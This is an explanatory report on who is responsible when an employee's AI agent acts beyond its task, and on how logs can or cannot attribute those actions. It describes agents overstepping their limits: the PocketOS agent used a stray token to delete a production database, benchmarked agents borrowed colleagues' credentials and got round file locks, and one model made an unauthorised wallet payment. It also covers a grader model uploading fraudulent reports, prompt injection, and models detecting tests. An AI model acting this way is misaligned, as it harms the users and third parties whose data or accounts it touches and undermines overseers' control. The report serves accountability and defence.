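# Who is responsible when an employee's AI agent goes beyond its task: attribution, proof and liability

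## AI agents at work and the questions of responsibility they raise

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line or a web browser. Employees use AI agents to write and test code, fill in web forms, gather data and draft documents. A chatbot only returns text, which a person may or may not act on, whereas an AI agent takes actions itself. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes this change as a move from "copilots" to "autopilots".

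Unlike a chatbot, which can suggest a destructive command but needs a person to type it, an AI agent can run the command on an employee's computer, under the employee's name, while the employee is in a meeting. If something goes wrong, someone has to determine whether the person or the software acted, what caused the act, and who bears the loss.

Part of the difficulty is that people instruct AI agents in ordinary language, which shows what the user wants less clearly than a click on a button and is harder for others to check afterwards. A request states a goal but leaves the steps open, so the agent has to interpret how much the user has authorised. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, treats this ambiguity as a main reason why AI agents need new access rules.

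### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot delete a file or open a web page by itself. A second program, called the harness, passes text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and applies the rules about when to stop and ask the user. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes Claude as the model and Claude Code as the harness.

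An AI agent acts through its tools, which let it read and edit files, run commands, search the web and control a browser. Users can add tools from other suppliers, but the harness's safety limits do not always cover them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives the example of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has a sandbox that restricts the files and network connections a command can reach. The sandbox covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex, so tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

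Finally, the AI agent needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys, tokens or login sessions that other systems accept as proof of identity. These determine what the agent can do in those systems and whose name its actions are recorded under.

### One task, from request to action

In an invented case, Dana, an engineer, finds that an automated test of her company's software is failing. She asks the coding agent on her work laptop to repair it, gives no other instruction, and turns to something else. The agent repairs the test, but it also runs a command on the laptop that deletes a shared folder of customer files. Then it opens a supplier's web portal, where Dana is logged in, and downloads the supplier's price lists.

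The repair required neither step, so both are out-of-scope actions, meaning actions by an AI agent that its task neither asked for nor needed. Colleagues notice the missing folder that afternoon. A few days later, the supplier notices the downloads and sees that they are recorded under Dana's name. Dana says she didn't do either and didn't know about them.

The same process produced both the repair and the damage. Bolin describes it for Codex, and other coding agents work in much the same way. When Dana sends her request, the harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the sandbox and the current folder, and finally her message. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command and reporting the output. If the model requests a tool call, the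 harness executes it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a final message, and a single request from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

According to Anthropic's guide, an agent fixing a failing test typically runs the tests, reads the error, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. Dana chose none of those steps and did not need to, because the product is designed to choose them for her.

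The deletion is another tool call in the series. The model outputs the text of a delete command, and the harness passes it to the laptop's operating system. The operating system checks whether Dana's account has permission to delete that folder, but not whether the deletion has anything to do with a failing test. The account has permission, so the operating system deletes the folder.

The download instead goes through Dana's browser. Anthropic's browser extension shares the browser's login state, so the AI agent can reach any site where the user is already signed in. The portal receives a request that carries Dana's session and returns the price lists, as it would for Dana. If the portal had shown a login page, the agent would have paused and asked her to handle it herself, but she was already signed in.

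Whether Dana is asked to approve each action beforehand depends on a setting. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness asks before file edits and shell commands. In recent versions, however, interactive sessions start by default in a mode where a classifier, another piece of software, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. An employee who never saw a command before it ran may have left the default setting unchanged. She also can't count on being able to undo the result. Claude Code copies a file before editing it so that the user can restore the old version, but it offers no similar way to undo actions on remote systems such as databases.

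### Why the agent works under the employee's login

The simplest reason is that nobody has to set anything up. A coding agent on a laptop runs inside the employee's own account and, according to Anthropic's guide, can run any command that the user could run. The browser extension likewise works with email, shared documents and other web applications as soon as the employee has signed in, with no separate connection to build for each.

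Vendors offer alternatives to using the employee's own login. Anthropic's documentation, quoted by the technology news site 9to5Mac, describes a browser pane with a clean profile, which has none of the user's saved logins. The company recommends it for sites that do not need the user's identity. A supplier's portal with customer-specific prices has to identify the customer, and the employee's login is the easy choice for such a site.

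It is less clear how common the practice is across all AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey report *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) found that 31% of organisations let AI agents operate under human users' identities, 43% relied on shared service accounts, which are accounts for programs, and 52% used workload identities, which identify a particular piece of running software. The figures add up to more than 100%, evidently because many organisations use more than one of these methods. The survey covered AI agents of every kind, including those that employees do not start themselves. According to the vendors' documentation, a coding or browser agent on an employee's own machine normally uses the employee's login.

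That arrangement has two problems. The first is that it gives the agent more access than its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the directorate wrote with cyber security agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, urges organisations never to grant AI agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. An engineer's ordinary login is broad by that standard because it opens everything her job requires, while the task at hand requires only a few source files.

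The other problem is confusion over who acted. South observes that systems often record an AI agent's request as if the user had made it. Specialists call this impersonation, in contrast to delegation, where the records name both the employee who gave authority and the AI agent that used it. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release for the same survey, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), puts the share of organisations that cannot clearly tell the two apart at 68%. Aembit, which sells identity products for software, commissioned the survey and has an interest in a high number. NIST, the US standards agency, has no such commercial interest but is concerned with the same problem. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to help access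 systems distinguish AI agents from people, and in February 2026 the team was still asking the industry how to do it.

### Attribution, responsibility and liability

"Who did this?" is what Dana's employer will want to know, and the supplier too. The phrase runs three questions together:

- Attribution is establishing which person or software performed an action, and for whom.
- Responsibility is having to explain and answer for an action, whether or not the law attaches a penalty.
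- Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to be punished for it.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the next. The portal's records can name Dana for something Dana did not do. Even if Dana did it, Dana may not be the one who must explain it, and having to explain it does not always mean having to pay.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recounted a news report that in August 2026 an AI assistant changed entries in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. It is clear which assistant acted and for whom, but the customer who lost the place still does not know whether to demand an explanation from the user, the assistant's vendor or the gym whose system accepted the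 change.

Someone can also take responsibility for a mistake without settling who is legally liable. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention the head of a company whose software quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent further errors. He took full responsibility for the mistake, but that doesn't establish whether a court would have held him to those prices. Official guidance can also assign responsibility in advance without settling liability. The framework in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), would make humans "meaningfully accountable" by fixing the points at which a person must approve. The approver then has to explain what was approved, but this doesn't determine who compensates an injured outsider.

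Liability can be settled while much else remains unexplained. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline refused to grant it. The customer took the dispute to a civil tribunal in British Columbia, which rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". This case is simpler than Dana's because the chatbot only supplied text. Such a ruling decides whether the customer or the airline bears the loss, but not which employee or supplier has to explain why the chatbot got the discount wrong.

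### Two senses of "agent"

Air Canada also suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Calling software an "agent" encourages that sort of argument, because the word means one thing in computing and another in law.

In computing, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and selects actions that should best achieve an objective set by a programmer or user. This definition covers both chess programs and coding agents, and it doesn't require anyone to make a promise. In law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The principal must also consent, and the relationship creates duties such as loyalty and care.

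Desai and Riedl identify three differences between agents in law and agents in computing. Software cannot consent to act for anyone. Sanctions that deter misconduct by legal agents, such as losing pay or owing damages, do not deter software. Agency law also covers outsiders who deal with the agent and need to know whom they are really dealing with, while the standard computing theory leaves these outsiders out. Kolt finds agency law more useful as a guide to the problems, but he too doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on software as they do on people.

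Dana can be her employer's legal agent because she has agreed to work under its direction, but the coding agent on her laptop cannot be her legal agent. Desai and Riedl worry that treating software as a legal person would shield the people behind it from liability. The Air Canada defence supports their concern, because if it had succeeded, the customer would have had a claim only against a chatbot.

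### Who may have to answer

Any responsibility therefore falls on people or companies. Dana is the obvious candidate because she set the task, started the AI agent and left it alone. Her employer is another candidate because it gave her the laptop and access to the customer files, either allowed the AI agent or failed to keep it out, and benefits when the work goes well.

The vendors, the companies that supply the AI agent or the model behind it, are also involved. One company may supply both, as Anthropic does with Claude Code and Claude, but the agent and the model can also come from different companies. According to Bolin, Codex can work with any model service that follows the same technical interface. The distinction matters for fault because the harness's vendor chose the default permission setting and the limits of the sandbox, while the model's vendor trained the model that proposed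 the delete command. If the harmful action ran through an added tool, the supplier of that tool may also bear some responsibility.

The last candidate for responsibility is the person who manipulates the AI agent, who may have no connection to the other candidates. One method is prompt injection, which is text in a page, file or message that an AI agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that secretly targets the AI agent monitoring the inbox and induces it to download malicious software. The manipulator can also be a colleague. In another of the directorate's examples, an insider asks an AI agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The AI agent deletes the logs because it has permission to do so, even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group.

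Something similar could have happened to Dana. If a comment in the test's source code contained an instruction to clear the shared folder, whoever wrote the comment belongs on the list, possibly at the top. The delete command would still have run on Dana's laptop, from her account, during a task she had set.

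## How agents come to act beyond the task

Dana's employer knows that a command deleted the customer folder, but a delete command looks the same whatever led to it. The agent may have used a credential it found to get around an obstacle. It may have read "repair this test" too broadly, or followed an instruction that someone planted in the source code. Dana may have approved every command in advance, so nothing stopped a bad one. Or she may have asked for the deletion herself and blamed the agent afterwards. These five explanations can overlap, but they differ in what the employee did, what the agent chose and what the permissions allowed.

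### Using a credential found along the way

An agent can get stuck on an ordinary task set by an employee, for example because a system rejects its login. The model then proposes another attempt, which may use a working credential from a file the agent can read. The receiving system checks whether the credential is valid but cannot detect that nobody meant the agent to have it.

PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, lost its database this way on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published his account the next day. The events ran as follows:

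1. Cursor, a coding agent that was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging, a test copy of the company's systems.
2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch. It chose to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It searched for a credential that would let it do so, and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
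4. The token also carried permission to delete volumes in production, the live system. The agent sent one delete request, and Railway's system executed it without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so the request deleted those too.

An AI agent from Cursor deleted PocketOS's entire database in about nine seconds. The company began rebuilding its records by hand, but *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported on 30 April that the data was back.

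According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decisions. He cited the missing confirmation step, the location of the backups and the token's broad permissions, and added that Railway had been promoting coding agents to its customers. Crane has an interest in this view, since the token was in his own company's files. Still, the agent's bad choices to delete a volume and use that token would not have affected any customers if the token had worked only for domains. The "confession" in his title is weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of an earlier action whether or not it is true.

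Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, measured how often agents use a colleague's credential. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a second AI model continue each one by writing the user's messages and the results of the agent's commands. In one scenario, the agent has to submit a code change, its own credential fails, and a colleague's valid credential is in a nearby file. The three models tested, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions. Some agents never came across the credential, so the rate among those that did must be higher.

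In one of these runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted the change from the colleague's account. When the simulated user objected, the model used the account again to withdraw the change. In a real company, the records would have shown the name of an employee who took no part in the task.

File locks held the agents back far less. When the task required a change to a read-only file, each model acted to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. An agent might reasonably think such a lock was a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against editing read-only files. The rate fell to zero for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Kimi K3 still acted against the rule in 13 sessions. Such a rule costs an employer almost nothing, but whether it is enough depends on the model.

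Such behaviour can also change from one model to the next. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. Escaping a sandbox is a related failure because the agent reaches beyond the files and connections it was given.

### Reading a request too broadly

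An employee who tells an agent to "clean up this folder" hasn't specified which files to keep, so the agent guesses. Permissions rarely prevent it from acting on a wrong guess, because an employee's account can usually delete far more than the employee wants deleted.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, built 500 harmless tasks that contain traps of this kind. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder with two junk files, two project files and an old backup, which is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. They illustrate the task with one run from each of four coding agents. Three deleted the backup, although the job could be finished without touching it.

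They also tested whether spelling out the limits helps. For 76 scenarios, they wrote two versions of the request, identical except for a block of text stating what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code overstepped in 0% to 3.9% of scenarios with the statement and 15.8% to 21.1% without it, depending on which of three models it ran. In the larger set of 500 tasks, where other features of the request also varied, the effect was much smaller, falling for one model from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Telling an agent what is off limits is therefore worthwhile, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

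An agent may also act when the user has only asked a question. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the user asks only "how" and "why" questions and never requests a change. Kimi K3 changed files anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. A human reviewer did not count some of these edits as overstepping because they touched only comments or notes, so the share that would bother a user is lower.

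The Australian gym booking is a small, everyday example of this. The user, Andrew, was fourth on a waiting list. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, he asked whether his assistant could move him to the top, and it reported that it had already cancelled the first person's place while testing what it could do. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the assistant to move him up. The difference affects his share of the blame, because only in the Axios version did he ask for the result rather than just for information. In both versions, the booking system let one customer's assistant cancel another customer's place.

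### Following planted instructions

In prompt injection, the employee does nothing unusual. Someone plants an instruction, for example in a comment in a test's source code, and the harness adds the comment to the prompt with the rest of the file. Harnesses label which text came from the user and which from a file, and vendors train models to respect the labels, but a model can still treat the comment as part of the job and follow the instruction.

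The person who wrote the comment does not need their own password, because the agent acts with Dana's permissions. The resulting command may be identical to one the agent would issue after reading her request too broadly, and the planted text may be the only evidence that distinguishes the two cases.

The rates above do not cover prompt injection. Qu and colleagues treat it as a separate problem, and Lim and Neo's scenarios have no attacker. Rates for prompt injection also need more caution than rates for accidents, because an attacker can keep rewording the planted text until it works. An agent that resists a fixed set of test messages may still follow a reworded one.

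### Acting on a blanket approval

Confirming every command soon becomes tedious for an employee, and most coding agents offer a setting that approves commands in advance. The employee contributes by choosing that setting, or by leaving it on where the employer or vendor has chosen it. The agent's choices may be no worse with the setting on, but nobody sees a bad one before the harness executes it.

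Qu and colleagues' results suggest that this makes a large difference. They ran the same three models in four agent products: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI with permissive settings, and OpenHands, which asks before it continues. The table gives the share of runs with at least one out-of-scope action.

| Agent product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
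| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product, OpenHands, and 27.7% in another, Claude Code. OpenHands also completed more of its tasks (74.8%, against 69.9% for Claude Code), although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out.

The products also differ in other ways, such as their standing instructions and tools, so asking for approval may not explain the whole gap. Because Qu and colleagues ran the agents with permission checks switched off, the 27.7% figure is not an estimate for Claude Code's current default, in which a classifier reviews most actions.

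A blanket approval lets the agent do more without changing what the employee asked for. If Dana had approved all commands in advance, the deletion would still be an out-of-scope action. She could truthfully say that she never saw the command, but her employer could reply that she had given up her chance to see it.

### Misuse by an employee who blames the agent

Suppose Dana wanted the supplier's price lists for a reason of her own. She could tell the agent to download them, or download them by hand while the agent was working on the test. Either way, she could later say that the agent had gone beyond its task. In the first case the agent would have chosen only how to carry out her request, and in the second it would have had no part in the download. The portal would accept both downloads because both would use Dana's permissions.

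Strictly speaking, neither download would be an out-of-scope action, because the employee either asked for it or did it herself. It looks like one only while her part stays hidden. The case is less clear if she types something like "get whatever you need from the supplier" and leaves the agent to infer what she means. She could then claim in her defence that it interpreted her request too broadly.

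None of these studies measures how often employees do this. They do show that agents sometimes do the same things unasked, so the excuse is believable whether or not it is true.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists 44 cases in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In none of them did the agent take effective steps to erase evidence from its transcripts or other logs. A missing transcript is therefore some reason to ask what the employee did, but a weak one, because METR relies mostly on public reporting and cannot rule out more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

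### The range of reported incidents

The benchmarks mostly concern files and code, while OpenAI's published reports of misbehaviour by its own agents cover a wider range. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 of them by mid-October. The earliest dates from January 2026 and the latest from 6 October, with most in May or June.

In one case, a model working on a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first rejected its request. In another, a model under test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In its written reasoning, the model raised the question of permission and then described the money as "effectively abandoned". In a third case, an AI model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

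The 19 cases can't be used to estimate how often agents go beyond their task, because the number of runs in which nothing went wrong isn't given. OpenAI discovered most of the out-of-scope actions months later, even though it had built the models and had direct access to the systems running them. An ordinary employer has less insight into its agents, so it can't count on finding out sooner.

METR's list has the same limit. METR scored 25 of the 44 incidents as involving both overreach and deception, but 18 of the 44 came from its own tests, which its staff picked because they were interesting.

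### What test rates can tell an employer

Test rates are most useful for comparison. When the tasks stay the same and only one thing changes, such as the model, the product or a written rule, the difference in rates is good evidence of that change's effect. An employer can use such comparisons to choose an agent or decide whether to require approvals.

The same rates aren't enough to predict how many incidents an employer will have. Each of Lim and Neo's credential scenarios is meant to include a failed login and a colleague's credential within reach, a combination that is rare in ordinary work. A rough estimate multiplies three numbers: the tasks given to agents, the share of tasks in which this situation arises, and the rate at which agents then use the credential. A hypothetical company gives its agents 10,000 tasks a year, and they use the credential in 6% of these situations. The company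 can expect six incidents a year if the situation arises in one task in 100, but only one in about 17 years if it arises in one task in 10,000. A benchmark supplies only the third number, and the employer has to find out the second for itself.

Records of real work give a better indication of how often this happens, but they are also incomplete. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for points where the developer objected to what the agent had done, and found 16,118 such episodes. In 38% of them the agent had broken an explicit instruction, in 27% it had misread what the developer wanted, and in 10% it had gone beyond the request on its own initiative (an episode could fall into more than one category). In nine out of ten episodes, the only harm was extra effort for the developer and lost trust. Only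 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent had crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorised to do, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation.

That is only partly reassuring, because the method finds only what a developer noticed and complained about in the conversation, and Dana was not watching. The sessions also come from public code repositories, where an agent may have less to damage than on a company's internal network. The model's judgements of how severe the damage was matched those of human experts only 64% of the time.

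Even an agent that never oversteps in 100 test runs could have a true rate of overstepping as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and Lim and Neo note that capable models increasingly do. The two started from real sessions partly to avoid this problem. In 900 runs, no model stated outright that it was under evaluation, though five runs were doubtful. But Lim and Neo's scan could detect only what the models wrote, and a model can suspect a test without saying so.

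A rate also doesn't show what happened in an individual case. If agents like Dana's borrow a colleague's credential 6% of the time, her account is possible, but she may also have downloaded the price lists herself, as the supplier suspects.

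## What ordinary logs record about employees and agents

Records might show who downloaded the price lists, which test rates can't do. Dana's laptop, the company's code repository, its cloud account and its internal web applications can each keep an audit log, a record of who did what to which resource and when. But these logs usually identify who acted only by account, and the agent was using Dana's account.

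Suppose the agent also saved its repair as a commit, a recorded change to the company's source code. It then used an access key on the laptop to delete the cloud copy of the customer folder, and used Dana's browser to mark the bug as fixed in the company's internal issue tracker. The table lists the traces of the agent's actions.

| Record | What it shows when the agent uses Dana's login | Clue that could separate them | How the clue is lost or forged |
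|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system audit event | Dana's user ID and login ID | Parent process | No logging rule covers the event, or nothing links the parent's number to a program |
| Shell history | Usually nothing | The command is missing | Dana can edit the file |
| Endpoint-security process tree | Dana's account, with the agent's program above the command | Chain of parent processes | The agent runs inside a generic program, or starts no new process |
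| Code commit | Dana as author | Co-author line | A setting removes it, and anyone can type it |
| Cloud audit log | Dana's cloud identity | None, unless the agent has its own role | Several agents share a role, or a person uses the agent's role |
| Internal web application log | Dana's account and session | None, unless the application has a field for agents | The application leaves the field empty for outside agents |

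### The login ID and the parent process

Linux can write an audit event when a process, meaning a running program, opens or deletes a file. Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* goes through a sample event field by field. An event for the deletion of the customer folder would look almost the same whether Dana typed the command or the agent ran it:

| Field | Meaning | Dana types the command | The agent runs it |
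|---|---|---|---|
| uid | User ID the process runs under | 1000 (Dana) | 1000 (Dana) |
| auid | Login ID, for the account that first logged in | 1000 (Dana) | 1000 (Dana) |
| ses | Login session | 1 | 1 |
| tty | Terminal | pts0 | pts0, or none |
| exe | Program | /usr/bin/rm | /usr/bin/rm |
| ppid | Number of the parent process | 2686, a shell Dana opened | 4120, a shell the harness started |

The login ID is the same because each Linux process copies it from the process that started it. When Dana logs in, the system assigns her login ID to the first process of her session. Her desktop then starts a terminal window, which starts a shell, the program that reads typed commands. She starts the harness from that shell, and the harness starts another shell, which runs the delete command. Nobody logs in again along the way, so the delete command runs with Dana's login ID.

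Switching accounts doesn't change the login ID either. *Tracking Linux UIDs across process creation* (2016) demonstrates this with a user whose ID is 1000. When he uses sudo, a command that gives him administrator powers, his user ID becomes 0, but his login ID stays at 1000, even in the next shell he opens. The login ID exists so that employees can't hide behind an administrator account. It also means that an agent's commands lead back to Dana even if the agent uses sudo.

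The login ID identifies the person who started the chain of processes, who may not be the person using it now. A user on a Red Hat mailing list reported that after he started an application from his own account, the audit log named him whenever a colleague used it to open files. An agent shared by a team could cause the same confusion if one member started it. A background program that the system starts belongs to no login session, and a reply on the Linux Audit mailing list (2017) gives its login ID as -1. An employer that runs its agent this way at least avoids logging the agent's actions under an employee's login ID.

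That leaves the parent process as the most useful field. It contains only a number, so an investigator needs a second record that connects 4120 with the harness. Linux also reuses these numbers over time. It may not have recorded the event, because it records only the files and actions that an administrator's rules cover.

The login ID can be wrong too. ATO Pathways' *Configure immutable Audit login UIDs* says that ordinary users can change it unless the administrator locks it. If the agent runs in a container, a closed-off environment on the same machine, the log may name an uninvolved employee. Red Hat's *Audit logs in enriched format log events for containers resolve to wrong UID/GID* describes a case where a user inside a container and another outside it both had the user ID 56789, and the log put the second user's name on the first user's commands.

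Windows has a similar record, event 4688, for each process that starts. The sample in Microsoft's *4688(S): A new process has been created* includes the account and the name of the parent program. According to EventSentry's *Event ID 4688*, the event's logon ID matches the one from the user's original login, so the agent's commands can be traced to Dana's login. Microsoft's *Command line process auditing* lists both the event and the recording of full command lines as not configured by default. If Dana's employer never turned them on, it can't recover the missing records now.

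### Shell history and process trees

Shells keep a history of commands so that users can repeat them. Bash, a common shell, saves what the user types at the prompt. An agent's harness usually runs its commands in a separate, non-interactive shell, and bash doesn't save those commands.

So if the agent ran the delete command, the command would normally be missing from Dana's history. It would also be missing if she had removed the line, since the history is a text file she can edit. If the command is there, that is some evidence that she typed it, though the agent could also have written to the file. By default, bash doesn't record the time of each command.

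Endpoint-security software, which companies install on laptops to detect attacks, can provide more detail. It typically records each process as it starts and the parent process that launched it. If Dana typed the delete command, the chain runs from her terminal to a shell to the command. If the agent ran it, the harness appears between the terminal and the command.

Finding the harness in the chain doesn't show that the agent chose the command. Dana could have asked for the deletion. Some coding agents also let the user type a shell command into the agent's window, and that command appears in the same place in the tree.

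The harness can also be hard to recognise because many agents run inside ordinary programs, such as a code editor or the general-purpose programs that run Python and JavaScript, as Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI*. An agent's built-in tools may also edit files without starting a new process, so the process tree shows nothing below the harness. If the harness exits while a command is still running, Linux gives the command a new parent process, which breaks the link to the harness unless the security software has already stored it.

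Canale and Soulis built an open-source detector for Windows. In addition to program names, it looks for a process that is connected to a known AI model service and has also started a shell. They tested it on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, and it detected every agent in most runs. However, it detected an agent that ran only intermittently in about one scan in three, and it missed agents in WSL 2, a Linux environment inside Windows. The detector runs once an hour, so it can help an employer find which laptops have agents, but a scan will rarely coincide with the few seconds in which an agent deletes a folder.

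### The author line of a commit

Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to source code, fills in a commit's author from a setting on the laptop. If the agent commits through Dana's shell, Git records Dana as the author. Anyone with access to the laptop could change the setting to any other name.

Some agents mark the commits they make. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), they usually add themselves as a co-author at the end of the commit message or add a line such as "Generated by: Claude". Less commonly, they appear as the commit's author.

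Whether a commit carries an agent marker depends on the product and its settings. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex commits under the developer's login and that fewer than 2% of its commits carry any marker. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace its marker with any text, and that Cursor lets users and administrators turn its marker off. In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, the default for naming the Copilot agent as co-author changed in three consecutive releases.

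A missing marker is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the code. A marker is better evidence that an agent wrote it, but because it is only text, Dana could add one to a commit she wrote herself.

Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute that the records could not resolve. The maintainer of an open-source media player rejected a contribution as probably AI-generated. The contribution changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, but its commits had no agent marker, and the contributor said that AI tools had only provided autocompletion.

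### Cloud and application logs

The cloud provider logs the deletion of the cloud copy. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, this log is called CloudTrail, and its entries include the identity behind a request, the action, the time and the network address. The agent used Dana's key on Dana's laptop, so these details would be the same if she had deleted the copy herself. An entry also includes a description of the program that sent the request, but the program supplies that description and can put anything in it.

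To distinguish agents from people in the log, AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends giving each type of agent its own role (an identity with its own permissions) with a recognisable name, such as "agent-role" followed by the agent's name. AWS also recommends tagging these roles as agents, but the tags appear mainly in entries for administrative requests, so the role's name is a more dependable way to identify an agent.

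Giving agents a separate role still leaves gaps in the log. Agents that share a role look alike, and an employee who manages to use an agent's role looks like the agent. Deletions of individual files may not appear at all, because CloudTrail records them only if the company turns on logging for that class of event.

The issue tracker has the same problem as the cloud log. It received a request from Dana's browser with Dana's session, so it recorded her account. Some applications record the agent and the person in separate fields. Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* explains how the company, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, logs the actions of its own AI agents. When one of them acts for a user, the log puts the agent in the user field and the person in a "delegator" field. Another field shows whether a person was present and approved the action or the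 agent acted on its own. In a log like this, an investigator who searched for Dana only in the user field would miss everything the agents did for her.

Even in Datadog's log, an empty agent field doesn't mean that a person acted. Datadog's own chat agent leaves these fields empty when the user works from the small inline panel instead of the full page. Actions by other suppliers' agents normally look like ordinary use of an access key, unless the agent connects through Datadog's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. The log marks actions made through that server.

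After an incident, an employer can't add a log field identifying the agent. As Pan notes in *The Ghost Employee in Your Audit Log*, a service that recorded only the user's name never collected that information.

### How many organisations can tell them apart

The Cloud Security Alliance survey suggests that many employers are in the same position as Dana's. The survey ran online in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. 32% of organisations reported being able to distinguish "very clearly" between the actions of AI agents and those of humans. The headline figure of 68% covers all the others, which may include some that can usually tell the two apart. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release leaves out the word "very".

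In the same survey, 69% of respondents agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or initiator, although only 25% agreed strongly. This is more encouraging than the headline result, though both can be true if, for example, an organisation can reconstruct an event from several logs but not from any one of them. Some answers may reflect expectations more than experience, because 18% of respondents reported using no AI agents.

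The vendor Aembit commissioned the survey and helped write the questions, and the sample was small, so 68% is best read as a rough indication. Datadog's documentation is better evidence that the problem is real, because a company has little reason to exaggerate the gaps in its own product.

### Inferring who acted from behaviour

If no log field identifies the agent, an investigator can look at how the action was done. People take time to type, and they move the mouse before they click, whereas an agent may fill in a form instantly.

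Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, tested this on a website that recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Seven browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and wrote forum posts there. Some agents pasted in whole texts, and those that pressed individual keys left less than 10 milliseconds between them on average, far less than the students did. A classifier trained on such behaviour identified the students and each of the agents almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.9994. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a score of 1 means there were none of either.)

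With only browser and computer features, such as screen size and fonts, the score fell to 0.82. These features would help even less with Dana's issue tracker, because the agent was working in her own browser.

Detectors designed for older kinds of automation do worse. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to distinguish human visitors from bots, then tested them on sessions in which Claude controlled a browser. Three of the four each classified 30.0% to 39.1% of these sessions as human.

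When the researchers added a third category for AI agents, the new detectors identified every agent session, even when the agent replayed recordings of real people's mouse movements. The agents were detectable because their automation software clicks by sending commands to the browser, which doesn't produce the stream of small signals that comes from a physical mouse or scroll wheel.

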